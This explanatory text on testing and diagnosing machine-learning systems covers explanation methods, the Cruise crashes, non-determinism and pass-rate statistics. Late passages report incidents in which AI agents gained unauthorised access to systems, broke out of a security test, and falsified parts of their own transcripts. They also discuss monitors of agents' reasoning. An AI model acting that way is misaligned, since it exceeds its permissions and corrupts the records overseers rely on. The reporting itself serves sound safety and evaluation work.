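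This routine does not work when the hypothetical detector misses vans in snow. Engineers can usually reproduce the failure by running the saved image through the same version of the model. But a large share of the model's parameters contribute to each output, and no single one is wrong the way the rounding was. Retraining changes almost all the parameters at once, and the Department of Defense points out that nobody can generally predict how, or by how much, performance will change as a result.

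### What opacity costs the tester

One consequence of opacity is that testers cannot justify interpolating between test points. Suppose the detector finds 40 out of 40 vans at both noon and dusk, and the buyer asks about late afternoon. Testers would have a reason to expect success if they knew that the detector relied on the outline of the roof, which looks much the same at all three times, but they would expect problems if they knew it relied on the length of the shadow. This is why the Department of Defense wants evidence that a model makes decisions for the right reasons, rather than succeeding by chance on a small number of test cases.

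Opacity also makes it harder to tell whether a repair has removed the cause of a fault. Suppose the detector misses 20 of 50 vans in snow. The developer adds 500 pictures of vans in snow and retrains, and the new version misses only 2 of the same 50. Perhaps the new model has learned to recognise a van against a white background, which the old one never had. But if the developer took all 500 pictures on sunny days, the new model may have learned to rely on the dark shadow beside a van, in which case it will fail again under cloud. If the 50 test pictures are sunny too, we would expect 48 successes whichever of these the model has learned.

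The programmer who fixed the rounding error could trace the failure to the old line by putting it back and seeing the failure return. Putting the old model back restores millions of parameters at once, so the same test shows only that the cause is somewhere among them.

### Which parts of an image matter

Several diagnostic methods try to identify the parts of an input that influenced an output. A saliency map does this with slopes. The tester takes the model's score for "van", f, and calculates how fast it would change if the brightness of each pixel, xᵢ, changed slightly:

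saliencyᵢ = |∂f/∂xᵢ|

Software then displays the pixels with the steepest slopes most brightly. If the snow lights up and the van doesn't, the tester has a reason to suspect shortcut learning. But the slope describes only how tiny changes to one image affect the score. When the score is close to 100%, the slope can be nearly zero even for the cue that made the score high.

Some maps also reveal very little about the model. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced a trained network's parameters with random numbers, layer by layer, until it had lost everything it had learned. This should completely change any explanation of the trained model. Plain slope maps did change, but maps from guided backpropagation, a popular variant, stayed much the same and still traced the edges of the objects in the picture. A person would probably find such a map convincing.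 Passing this check is only a minimum, since a map can depend on the parameters and still mislead.

Shapley values measure the effect of removing whole parts of the image, and they account for the order of removal. They come from game theory, which uses them to divide a team's winnings among the players. Suppose a tester covers either the van or the background in one picture and records the score for "van" from two hypothetical models.

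| Visible parts | Model that adds up cues | Model that needs only one cue |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10% | 10% |
| Van only | 50% | 90% |
| Background only | 30% | 90% |
| Both | 90% | 90% |

For the model that adds up cues, revealing the van raises the score by 40 points if the background is hidden and by 60 if it is visible. The van's Shapley value is the average, 50 points. The background's is the average of 20 and 40, or 30 points, and together the two values account for the full rise from 10% to 90%. With n parts, the general formula is

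φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where S runs over every set of parts that excludes part i, |S| is the number of parts in it, and v(S) is the score when only those parts are visible.

The model that needs only one cue shows why the order matters. Its score stays at 90% when either the van or the background is covered alone, so a tester who covered one part at a time would conclude that neither mattered, but the van and the background each have a Shapley value of 40 points.

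An image divided into 20 patches has 1,048,576 possible sets of visible patches, so software normally estimates the values from a random sample of them. The version the Department of Defense describes refits the model without each input, which is rarely practical for a large vision model. Covering patches takes less computation, but someone must decide whether to grey out, blur or fill the covered patches with other scenery. That choice can change the values, and the model may behave oddly on half-grey pictures because it was never trained on any.

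Local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, or LIME, approximate the model near one input. The software makes perhaps 1,000 copies of the image with random patches hidden, runs the model on each, and gives more weight to copies that resemble the original. It then fits a simple formula to the scores:

g(z) = w₀ + w₁z₁ + … + wₘzₘ

Here zᵢ is 1 if patch i is visible and 0 if it is hidden, and the weight wᵢ estimates how much that patch adds to the score. The tester needs no access to the model's internals. However, the weights depend on how the software divides the image, how many copies it makes and how fast the weighting falls off. A straight-line formula may also fit badly. For the model that needs only one cue, fitting the four rows of the table with equal weight gives the van and the background 40 points each, and predicts a score of 110% for the full picture. Testers should check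 how well the formula fits before they interpret its weights.

A developer who wants to hide how a model behaves can defeat both methods. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) describes classifiers built to discriminate by race on real records but switch to a harmless rule on the artificial records that explanation software generates (SHAP is a common program for Shapley values). The explanations showed only the harmless rule. A tester who depends on a supplier's explanations should at least repeat the important ones with real inputs.

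### Tracing an output to the training examples

Influence functions estimate which training examples pushed the model towards a particular answer. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought the method from statistics to modern machine learning. It estimates how the model's error on a test image t would change if training image z counted slightly more:

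influence(z, t) = −∇L(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

L is the loss, a measure of the model's error, and ∇L lists how the loss changes with each parameter. H describes how the average training loss curves around the final parameters. If the influence is positive, giving z more weight would increase the loss on t. Removing z from a set of N training examples should change the loss on t by about −influence/N.

For the missed vans in snow, the software would rank the training images by influence, and an engineer would look at the worst few dozen. These might be snow pictures in which labellers overlooked the vans. The engineer could then correct those labels, retrain the model and see whether the misses disappear.

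The formula assumes that training ended at a single best set of parameters, which large networks don't have. For a model with 100 million parameters, H would have 10 million billion entries, so software has to approximate it. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, compared the estimates with the results of retraining. The estimates were fairly accurate for shallow networks but often poor for deeper ones, and their accuracy varied with the network's width and training settings. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions Are the Answer, Then What Is the Question?*, gave part of the reason. The estimates match how a trained model would change if the developer adjusted it gently, rather than how it would change if the developer retrained it from the start without the example.

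A more basic limit for testers is that influence functions rank only the images in the training set, so they cannot identify missing images. If the detector misses vans in snow because the training set has no images of them, the ranking will still have a top entry, which will distract testers from the gap in the data.

The method also requires access to the model's internals and training data, which outside testers often lack. Sandia National Laboratories' guide *Test and Evaluation of Systems with Embedded Machine Learning Components* (Smith, Martinez and colleagues) notes that many development decisions are hard to work out from the deployed system alone. Its assessment steps include reviewing the developer's explanation methods, inspecting the data and, where possible, training the model again independently.

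### Tracing the computation

Researchers use circuit tracing to look for the steps between a network's input and its output. The network's internal activity on a given input is a long list of numbers. Researchers train a second model to re-express that list as a combination of features, each of which ideally responds to something a person can name. They then work out which features drive which others and draw the result as a graph. To test the graph, they suppress a feature and see whether the output changes.

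The last step matters because a feature can be active without affecting the answer. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes a language model that had to name the colour of grass. Two features were active on the same word, and both responded to text about green and seemed to promote green-related words. Suppressing the first changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while suppressing the second had no effect. But when researchers suppressed that second feature and asked for the web colour code for green, the model gave the code for blue.

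Anthropic then tested how well a language model could rank groups of three to five similar features to find the one that mattered. The score was 0 if the right feature always came first and 1 if it always came last, so random ordering would average 0.5. When the model had only the standard descriptions of what activates each feature and which words it promotes, the score was 0.446, barely better than chance. Adding each feature's connections to later features improved the score to 0.355. The test covered only ten groups, and Anthropic presents the work as preliminary, but the result is a reason for caution about diagnoses based on which features were active when a failure occurred.

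Intervening on the model's activity can show that a feature contributed to a particular output, but not why training produced that feature or whether removing it would damage other answers. To learn about the effect of the training data, testers have to change the data and retrain, and even then the new model may differ because of the random seed rather than the changed data. For the invented detector, it is usually easiest to change the input. Replacing the snow behind a missed van with sand, as in a metamorphic test, directly checks the effect of the background.

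Researchers disagree about how far circuit tracing can go. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) reported that its tracing method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts tried. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering towards methods it could test on practical problems.

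Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar change. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December, Lindsey (2026) writes that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, and that the team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety within six to 18 months, partly because of a growing need to find the root causes of incidents. Translating a model's internal activity into text is proving easier, and Anthropic already bases monitors on such tools, though Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

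*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one of these tools. One language model turns a model's internal activations into a written description, and another tries to reconstruct the activations from the description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions showed cases in which the model had recognised a test without mentioning it. The researchers confirmed their findings by other methods, which was necessary because training does not explicitly reward a description for being faithful. In a separate benchmark, AI agents were better at working out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model when they had this tool.

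In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, a more optimistic essay from the company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the evidence that networks mix unrelated concepts in the same neurons. Almost no neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early vision model, were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100% were after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data. Cammarata calls the claim a working hypothesis. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the pseudonymous testingthewaters (2026) finds the work well reasoned but notes that nobody outside the leading laboratories knows whether it applies to their unpublished architectures. If the claim holds for detectors, testers could look for a neuron that responds to snow, but they would still have to suppress it to find out whether it causes the missed vans, as the two green features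 show.

### Two crashes and where the explanations stopped

Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary that ran driverless taxis in San Francisco, had two crashes in 2023 that show how far investigators can trace a failure. In March, one of its cars ran into the back of an articulated bus. When Cruise recalled the software in 300 cars, it explained that the car had seen both halves of the bus before the rear half blocked its view of the front half. The software then predicted the bus's movement from the front half, which it could no longer see, and braked too late for the rear half directly ahead.

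This account names a function, a condition that triggers the failure and other vehicles that might be affected, such as lorries with trailers. An engineer could build a test from it, but it does not explain why development produced software with that weakness.

On 2 October, a car driven by a human hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of another Cruise car, which ran over her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise commissioned a report from a law firm and a technical report from the engineering company Exponent. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the timelines from both reports. The table traces the causes backwards from the dragging.

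| Question | Answer in Koopman's reconstruction |
|---|---|
| Why did the car drag her? | It began to pull over 0.05 seconds after stopping, while she was underneath. |
| Why did it pull over? | Its software had classified the crash as a side impact. A map error also contributed. |
| Why a side impact? | The classification relied on tracking just before impact, when the car's own body hid much of her from its lidar (laser) sensors. |
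| Why was the tracking poor? | The software dropped her track two seconds before impact and then recognised her only intermittently. No deeper cause appears. |
| Why did it not see her afterwards? | A side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout. The software briefly detected them but did not classify or track them. No deeper cause appears. |

Investigators could get this far because the car recorded intermediate results, such as which objects it was tracking and what kind of collision it had inferred. They could also answer some questions about what might have happened. The pedestrian entered the car's lane 21.5 feet ahead of it, 0.78 seconds before impact, and Exponent calculated from physics alone that braking at that moment would have prevented the collision. Finding out whether the software would have kept tracking her after different training requires experiments on the model,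 and Koopman reports none.

Exponent found no hardware or software failure. Koopman takes this to mean that investigators must look beyond broken parts to functional insufficiencies, where a system works as built but its design cannot cope with the situation. The public record may also omit some of what Cruise knew. Exponent's report is heavily redacted, and Koopman advises readers to assume that both reports present Cruise as favourably as possible.

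The engineer Mary Cummings analysed both crashes with a taxonomy adapted from the Swiss cheese model of human error. In that model, an organisation has several layers of defence, each with holes, and an accident happens when the holes line up. As the Department of Defense summarises her analysis, there were failures in all four layers:

- oversight, because the state had no mandatory standards for the design and operation of autonomous vehicles;
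- design, because the cars relied on neural networks that could not forecast indirect consequences, such as what follows when a pedestrian steps in front of a neighbouring car;
- maintenance, because road maps did not show the correct number of lanes;
- testing, because nobody had explored the full operational domain for all the safety-critical features.

These categories help to assign responsibility, since a regulator, a developer and a map team can each see what to change. They are much less useful for diagnosis, because almost any accident with an AI component will suggest in hindsight that testing was incomplete, and the category does not tell the developer which scenes to add. The guidebook also attributes all these failures to the cars' computer vision networks. That is hard to reconcile with Koopman's timeline, in which a map error and the decision to move without waiting for a remote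 operator both contributed. The car was designed to pull over by itself after a collision, and changing that design would probably have prevented the dragging even with the same vision software.

Such records can be thin. *CEDAR-42001* (2026), an audit framework for AI in physical systems, has 159 questions, which its developers later tried to answer for the October crash from public sources. They could assess only 51, leaving 108 open. Of the 51, 50 revealed a shortcoming, though the developers acknowledge that reports about a failure naturally document what went wrong.

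Recent incidents with AI agents have also produced broad diagnoses. In July 2026, Anthropic reported three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed these cases, and one from a British government test, to poor operational security, motivated reasoning and a willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The last two describe the models' behaviour more than its cause. Anthropic was still conducting a deeper analysis at the time.

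### Whether high-stakes systems need models that people can read

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks developers should avoid the diagnostic problem by using models that people can understand directly. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she argues that a separate explanation must sometimes be wrong about the model it explains, because if it always matched the model, nobody would need the model. If an explanation is right 90% of the time, the user doesn't know which cases are in the other 10%.

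Her best evidence comes from data with a few meaningful columns. A list of three rules about age, sex and past offences was about as accurate as COMPAS at predicting whether people would be arrested again. COMPAS is a commercial risk score that American courts have used, and its formula is secret. A tester can read the three rules, work out the prediction for every possible person and identify the rule behind any mistake.

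The evidence for images is weaker. Rudin and her colleagues developed a network that classifies birds by comparing parts of a picture with typical parts from its training images, such as a particular kind of wing. It was about as accurate as similar opaque networks. But the comparison still takes place inside a learned network. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues showed in *This Looks Like That... Does It?* (2021) that image compression or noise too faint for people to see could make the network match parts that look nothing alike. A van detector of this type might reveal that it had matched a van to a patch of snow, which would be useful, but testers could not trust every match.

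Some researchers and engineers, however, hold that good evidence about behaviour can be enough. The philosopher Alex John London, in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), observes that doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century on evidence that it worked, before anyone understood how. The 299-trial demonstration likewise supports a claim about the invented detector's reliability, whatever the detector relies on. The comparison with medicine is limited, because a detector changes with every retraining while aspirin is the same molecule in every batch.

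Engineers can also control hazards at the level of the whole system. In system-theoretic process analysis, an established safety method, analysts start from the harm to avoid, map which parts of the system control which others, and look for commands that would be unsafe in some situation. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) found that the method applies to machine learning systems with few adaptations, despite their opacity. For the Cruise car, an analyst could have identified "start moving after hitting something" as a dangerous command without knowing how the vision software worked.

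Runtime monitors offer the most direct evidence. The Cruise car stopped dragging the pedestrian because a monitor detected that a wheel was slipping. The monitor had no information about a person, and the response was slow, but without it the car might have continued for up to 100 feet. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a security test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) reports OpenAI's conclusion that its current monitor of agents' written reasoning, which was not running at the time, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

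The same incident showed the weakness of records that the model itself writes. The outside investigators, from the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts. They found that the agents had successfully falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts evaluated, all on a small scale, and could not rule out better forgeries. They also could not run the main model again to test their ideas. Henry uses the case to argue for tools that read a model's internal activity, but accepts that such tools are immature. Lindsey adds that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so monitors that read only text may catch less in future.

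Which side is right depends largely on the claim a tester has to support. If the invented detector's trials match the conditions in which it is used and the model stays fixed, behavioural evidence can support a reliability figure, and an unreliable explanation adds little. To claim that a repair will work in cloudy weather, the tester needs either trials in cloudy weather or good evidence about what the model relies on. For a risk score based on ten columns of records, a developer should have to justify choosing an opaque model over a readable one of equal accuracy. For images, nobody has yet shown that readable models remove the need for extensive trials.

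Both approaches depend on good records. The Department of Defense compares runtime recording to the diagnostic port in a car and the flight recorder in an aircraft. Developers often remove such instruments before a system enters service because they take up space, add weight and use power, so a buyer who wants them has to require them in the contract. For the invented detector, a useful record would include the original image, the exact model version, the scores for all four vehicle types, the reporting threshold, and the drone's height and camera settings. With only the final report, testers could tell that the detector missed a van, but not whether the score for "van" was just below the threshold or near zero.

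The records should come from the surrounding system, where the model cannot alter them, and the developer should keep a working copy of every version that flew. Koopman found that the Cruise reports did not mention a methodical plan to preserve evidence such as the vehicle's configuration. With the image and the model version that flew, an engineer can replay a failure, change one thing at a time and see what makes the van reappear. This is straightforward as long as the model always gives the same answer for the same image.

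## Systems that give different outputs for the same input

Replaying a saved input does not always reproduce a failure. A finished model is a fixed formula and should in principle give the same output for the same input, but variation can enter at five points.

| Where variation enters | What varies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Starting parameters, order of examples, random alterations to images | Two detectors trained on the same pictures disagree about a truck |
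| Sampling of outputs | A random draw among possible next words | A language model words the same report in two ways |
| Order of arithmetic | Rounding, when chips or programs add the same numbers in different orders | Scores differ slightly between two types of chip |
| Batching | The other requests a server handles at the same moment | An answer changes because the server is busier |
| Environment | Anything around the model that testers did not record | An agent's web search returns a new page |

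Chandrasekaran and colleagues attribute non-determinism to the statistical nature of learning algorithms. That explains why two training runs produce different models, but not why one finished model gives different answers on different days.

Developers of language models add some of the randomness on purpose. The model writes one token, or word fragment, at a time. It gives each possible token a score, yᵢ, and software converts the scores into probabilities and draws a token at random:

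pᵢ = e^(yᵢ/T) / Σ e^(yⱼ/T)

T is a setting called the temperature. If two tokens have probabilities of 60% and 40% at T = 1, lowering T to 0.5 changes them to 69% and 31%. At temperature 0, the software always picks the token with the highest score. Most image classifiers also report the class with the highest score.

A model that always gives the same output for the same input can still seem non-deterministic if it is sensitive to tiny changes in the input. Suppose a detector calls a vehicle a van in one video frame and a truck in the next, although the frames look identical. Camera noise makes the pixels slightly different, which may be enough to change the answer. Testers can check for non-determinism by running one saved frame 100 times. If all 100 answers agree, more reruns will reveal nothing, and the testers need to try slightly altered images instead. A model can also have both problems,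 since a sensitive model can turn a tiny rounding difference between runs into a different answer.

### Identical training runs, different models

In *Problems and Opportunities in Training Deep Learning Software Systems*, Pham, Qian and colleagues (2020) trained each network 16 times with the same data, algorithm and settings. For one small network, accuracy ranged from 87.8% to 98.6%, even after excluding runs that had failed outright.

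They then fixed all the random seeds and trained a larger image classifier 16 times on the same hardware. Accuracy still ranged from 77.3% to 80.2%. The remaining variation came from the software. Some libraries time several ways of doing a calculation and keep the fastest, which may differ between runs. Parallel threads can also add numbers in whatever order they finish.

Accuracy on one class, camels, ranged from 38.1% to 90.5% across the 16 models. Those percentages match 8 and 19 correct answers out of 21, so there were probably few camel pictures. Even so, a buyer who needed the system to recognise camels would want to know which model they were getting. Pham and colleagues surveyed 901 researchers and practitioners, and 83.8% did not know or were not sure that software could cause such variation.

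*Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021) measured each source of randomness separately and found that all had nearly the same effect on the spread of results. Variation in low-level software could affect the spread as much as changing all the starting parameters. Removing only one source therefore leaves most of the spread.

*Measuring Deep Learning Performance* (Coakley and Gundersen, 2026), the largest recent study, reports 186 experiments, each run with 100 seeds and everything else kept fixed. For image classifiers, average accuracy did not predict how consistent the results were. Forecasting models produced nearly three times as many unusually poor runs as image classifiers did. Most studies use three to ten runs, so they would often miss these poor ones.

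A tester who receives one finished detector can measure it directly and need not consider how detectors from other training runs would have scored. Variation between training runs matters when a developer claims that a new method is better based on a single run. It also matters when a supplier keeps retraining, because each new version may perform differently. If one training run in 20 gives a poor model, a supplier who retrains weekly will produce two or three poor models a year on average. Because of underspecification, the standard test score may not reveal them.

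### How the order of addition changes a sum

Computers store most fractions and large numbers with a limited number of significant digits, and round after each addition. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4:

(1,000 + 4) + 4 = 1,000 + 4 = 1,000

1,000 + (4 + 4) = 1,000 + 8 = 1,010

The exact answer is 1,008. In the first line, rounding removes each 4 separately. In the second, the sum of the two 4s is large enough to affect the third digit.

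The order of addition also changes results in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in language models. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that sums 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. Adding the two small numbers together first gives about 1.008, while adding them to 1 one at a time gives exactly 1. With 32-bit numbers, both orders give the same result.

Yuan and colleagues give the usual explanation for why the order changes. Graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most large models, divide a sum among many threads, and the order depends on how the chip schedules them. This can happen during training, but *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a technical article from the AI company Thinking Machines, argues that it does not explain why language models give different outputs in use. Multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on one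 GPU gave identical results, and the software that generates text rarely needs operations whose result depends on which core finishes first.

Thinking Machines traces the variation to batching instead:

1. A server collects requests from many users and processes them together in a batch.
2. If the batch is large, each core can calculate whole sums by itself. If it is small, some cores would be idle, so the software splits each sum among several cores and adds up their partial results.
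3. Splitting a sum changes the order of addition, and so changes the rounding.
4. The scores for the next token shift slightly. If two tokens are almost tied, the other one may come out ahead.
5. Every later token depends on the earlier ones, so the two texts grow apart.

The server would repeat its outputs if it received exactly the same requests together. But users cannot see or control what other people send, so the variation looks random to them.

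Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to a language model with 235 billion parameters, at temperature 0. The model gave 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 of them continued with Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". Both are correct, so either would pass a factual check, but a test that compared the text with a stored answer would have failed most of the 1,000 answers.

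### What repeatability costs

The remedy is to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. For matrix multiplication, the engineers used one method for all batches. For attention, the step in which the model combines information from earlier tokens, they split each sum into pieces of a fixed size rather than into a fixed number of pieces. A sum over 1,000 entries, for example, always splits into three pieces of 256 and one of 232. With these changes, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

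Making the outputs repeatable slowed the system. In a separate speed test, a smaller model on one GPU produced 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens each. Ordinary software took 26 seconds, the first repeatable version took 55, and a version with faster attention took 42, or about 60% longer than normal. Thinking Machines had not put much effort into optimisation, and the performance loss on matrix multiplication alone was only about 20%.

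The fix works on only one type of chip, because different GPUs use different methods of addition. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) extends it to three types. In all seven cases tested, the paper's software gave identical results for the layers that do most of the calculation. It ran 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast, an earlier method from Yuan and colleagues that reduces the differences by calculating with 32-bit numbers. Because LayerCast is also a protective method, the new software is slower relative to ordinary software than these figures suggest. The paper also describes a system called LLM-42, which generates text the fast way, periodically checks it against a repeatable calculation, and goes back if the two differ. LLM-42 does this extra work only for requests that need repeatability.

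In their experiments, outputs also varied because the standard template for one model inserts the current date into every prompt. When a series of tests ran past midnight, up to 37.6% of prompts seemed to give different outputs on different GPUs, but the cause was the new date. Testers should therefore save the full text that reaches the model, not just the part they wrote.

### Repeated runs at "deterministic" settings

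In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) ran five language models ten times each on eight multiple-choice tasks, at temperature 0 with a fixed random seed. On some tasks, the best and worst scores differed by up to 15 percentage points. The total score can also hide how many individual answers change. On a set of college mathematics questions, one model answered 75% correctly in at least one of the ten runs, but only 3% in all ten. The models are old, and most ran on services that the researchers did not control. When they ran a small model on their own GPUs without the usual speed optimisations, its outputs did not vary.

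Yuan and colleagues ran four models at temperature 0 on two types of GPU, with two or four GPUs and three batch sizes, for a total of 12 configurations. With 16-bit numbers (bfloat16), one reasoning model's accuracy on a mathematics competition had a standard deviation of nine percentage points across the configurations. That is less than three of the competition's 30 questions, but the length of the answers also varied by thousands of tokens. With 32-bit numbers, the variation in both accuracy and length almost disappeared.

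Variation also affects agents, which work through a task in many steps and use tools. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran each of 12 combinations of model, supporting software and temperature ten times on 500 programming tasks. The best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the combination. A reported improvement of two or three points based on single runs may therefore be due to chance alone.

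How much temperature 0 helps depends on the task. *M-GATE* (2026), a test of grammar and translation, treats output at temperature 0 as nearly deterministic, because the remaining variation affects only the few items where the model's top answers are almost equally likely. Bjarnason and colleagues found that their agents' scores varied at least as much at temperature 0 as at the usual settings, probably because agent runs are long. The runs usually diverged within the first few percent of tokens, which left many steps in which the agent could take a different route. Some services do not offer the setting. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) reports that users could not change GPT-5's temperature. The model's overall success rate was still close to 96% in each of three runs, but the number of valid test cases it wrote changed for ten of the 43 requirements.

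### From a pass to a pass rate

Suppose the operators of the invented drone add a language model that turns the detector's output from each mission into a written report. A test item is one recorded mission, and a run passes if the report lists every vehicle correctly. If one mission passes on 90% of runs, a tester can learn little about that rate from a single pass. The chance of five passes in a row is 0.9⁵, or 59%.

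An average of 90% over many missions could also come from a model that always succeeds on nine missions out of ten and always fails on the tenth. In that case, 90% of missions would pass five times running, not the 59% expected if each run had an independent 90% chance of passing. Testers can distinguish these two systems only by running each mission several times. Consistent failures are also easier to investigate, because engineers can reproduce them. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that use office software, one model scored 0.10 on an expenses task in all three runs, which suggests a systematic fault rather than bad luck. Two other models had the same best score of 0.80, but one of them could not repeat it reliably.

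Bjarnason and colleagues calculate two measures from repeated runs. If a task succeeded in c of m runs, then

chance that all k runs succeed = C(c, k) / C(m, k)

chance that at least one succeeds = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of m. Averaging over all tasks gives the two measures, pass^k and pass@k. One agent succeeded on 34.4% of single attempts. It solved 52.9% of tasks at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% all five times. If every task had been equally hard, those last two figures would have been about 88% and 0.5%. Much of the variation was therefore between tasks rather than between runs.

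The right measure depends on how the agent is used. If a programmer can run it five times and automatically check which answer works, the 52.9% is relevant. If operators will act on whatever report they get, they need to know how often the agent succeeds on every run.

### More items or more runs

The uncertainty in an average pass rate has two sources: some missions are harder than others, and the same mission can pass once and fail the next time. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, shows how to combine them. Let B be the variance between items in their true pass rates, and W the average variance between runs of the same item. Averaging K runs of each item divides W by K. It does nothing to B, because rerunning a hard mission does not make it easier. Averaging over n independent items then divides the whole sum by n:

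standard error = √[(B + W/K) / n]

Suppose the testers run 200 missions five times each, with B = 0.04 and W = 0.05. The standard error is √[(0.04 + 0.05/5) / 200], or about 1.6 percentage points. A common mistake is to treat all 1,000 runs as independent, which gives √[(0.04 + 0.05) / 1,000], or about 0.9 points. For pass-or-fail results, B + W equals p(1 − p), where p is the average pass rate, so these variances fit a rate of 90%. At that rate, the correct 95% confidence interval is roughly 87% to 93%, while the mistaken one is roughly 88% to 92%.

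Testers can calculate the standard error without estimating B and W. They can average the five runs of each mission, calculate the standard deviation of the 200 averages, and divide it by √200.

| Items | Runs of each | Total runs | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 2.1 |
| 200 | 5 | 1,000 | 1.6 |
| 200 | 10 | 2,000 | 1.5 |
| 200 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 1.4 |
| 400 | 5 | 2,000 | 1.1 |
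| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.9 |

For a fixed total number of runs, new items always reduce the standard error more than repeats do. But a new item may require another flight and a person to label the footage, whereas a rerun needs only computing time. If preparing an item costs r times as much as running it once, the most economical number of runs per item is √(r × W/B). With the variances above, this gives five runs per mission when preparing a mission costs 20 times as much as running it once.

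Repeated runs are more useful when testers compare two versions on the same items. An item that is hard for one version is usually hard for the other, so most of the variation in difficulty cancels out and the variation between runs remains. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that variation between runs typically made up most of the remaining variation. On a programming test with 164 questions, two models had to differ by about 11 percentage points for a statistically significant result if testers ignored the pairing. Comparing them question by question and averaging many runs reduced the required difference to between two and four points.

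Testers may care only about a particular list of missions, such as ten that the operators fly every week. Variance between missions then no longer adds to the uncertainty, and testers can reduce what remains only by running those missions more times. But the result applies only to those missions.

Like the zero-failure formula, this one assumes that items are independent, so it understates the standard error if ten missions come from the same flight. Miller found that accounting for this tripled the standard error on one reading test with several questions about each passage. *evalci* (2026) provides software for such calculations, though its statistical methods are decades old.

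### Regression tests as statistical comparisons

A conventional regression test compares each new output with a stored one and fails if they differ. This is too strict for a language model. In experiments by Atil and colleagues, one model gave the same answer in all ten runs on 99.6% of questions about navigation, but used exactly the same words on only 46%. The test should therefore check the facts in the output rather than its wording.

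Even an unchanged system will fail some test items by chance. If each of 200 test missions passes 90% of the time, about 20 will fail in every test, mostly different ones each time. Rerunning failed items until they pass is a poor solution, because a mission that fails half the time will pass at least once in three attempts 87.5% of the time.

*When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) uses a method based on McNemar's 1947 test. The tester ignores items that both versions of the model pass or both fail. Of the rest, b items passed with the old version and failed with the new one, and c items did the opposite. If the new version is no worse, each of these changes is equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The tester calculates the chance of getting at least b heads in b + c tosses, and raises an alarm if it is below a limit such as 5%.

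Suppose the old report writer passes 180 of the 200 missions and the new one passes 172, with 14 missions changing from pass to fail and six from fail to pass. The chance of at least 14 heads in 20 tosses of a fair coin is 5.8%, so there is no alarm. If 15 missions had changed to fail and five to pass, the corresponding chance would be 2.1%, and the developer would have to investigate.

The new version may be worse even if the test raises no alarm. With 14 missions worse and six better, the estimated drop is four percentage points, but the data are compatible with a drop of nearly eight. A buyer who cannot tolerate a drop of more than five points should accept the new version only if the upper limit of the plausible drop is below five. Here the testers would need more missions or more runs before they could accept it. If they run each mission several times, they can compare the two versions'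 pass rates on each mission and calculate the standard error from the differences.

With enough items, such tests can detect very small changes. Kübler and colleagues detected accuracy losses as small as 0.3% in language models compressed to run faster, without flagging changes that provably made no difference to the calculation apart from rounding. Repeated runs can also detect small changes, but the number needed rises steeply as the change shrinks. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites a calculation by Bjarnason and colleagues that detecting a gain of two points on their programming tasks takes about nine runs, while detecting a gain of one point takes about 36.

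Kübler and colleagues recommend removing items whose results are unlikely to change, since these add cost without helping the comparison. In one large benchmark, they could drop almost half the questions and keep most of those whose results changed. This makes sense for routine updates, but testers should still run the full set before a major release because an item that has never failed might be the first to reveal an unexpected fault. For a mission that must almost never fail, an average over the suite is not enough, and testers need the long, unbroken run of passes that the zero-failure formula requires.

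### Whether fixing the seed solves the problem

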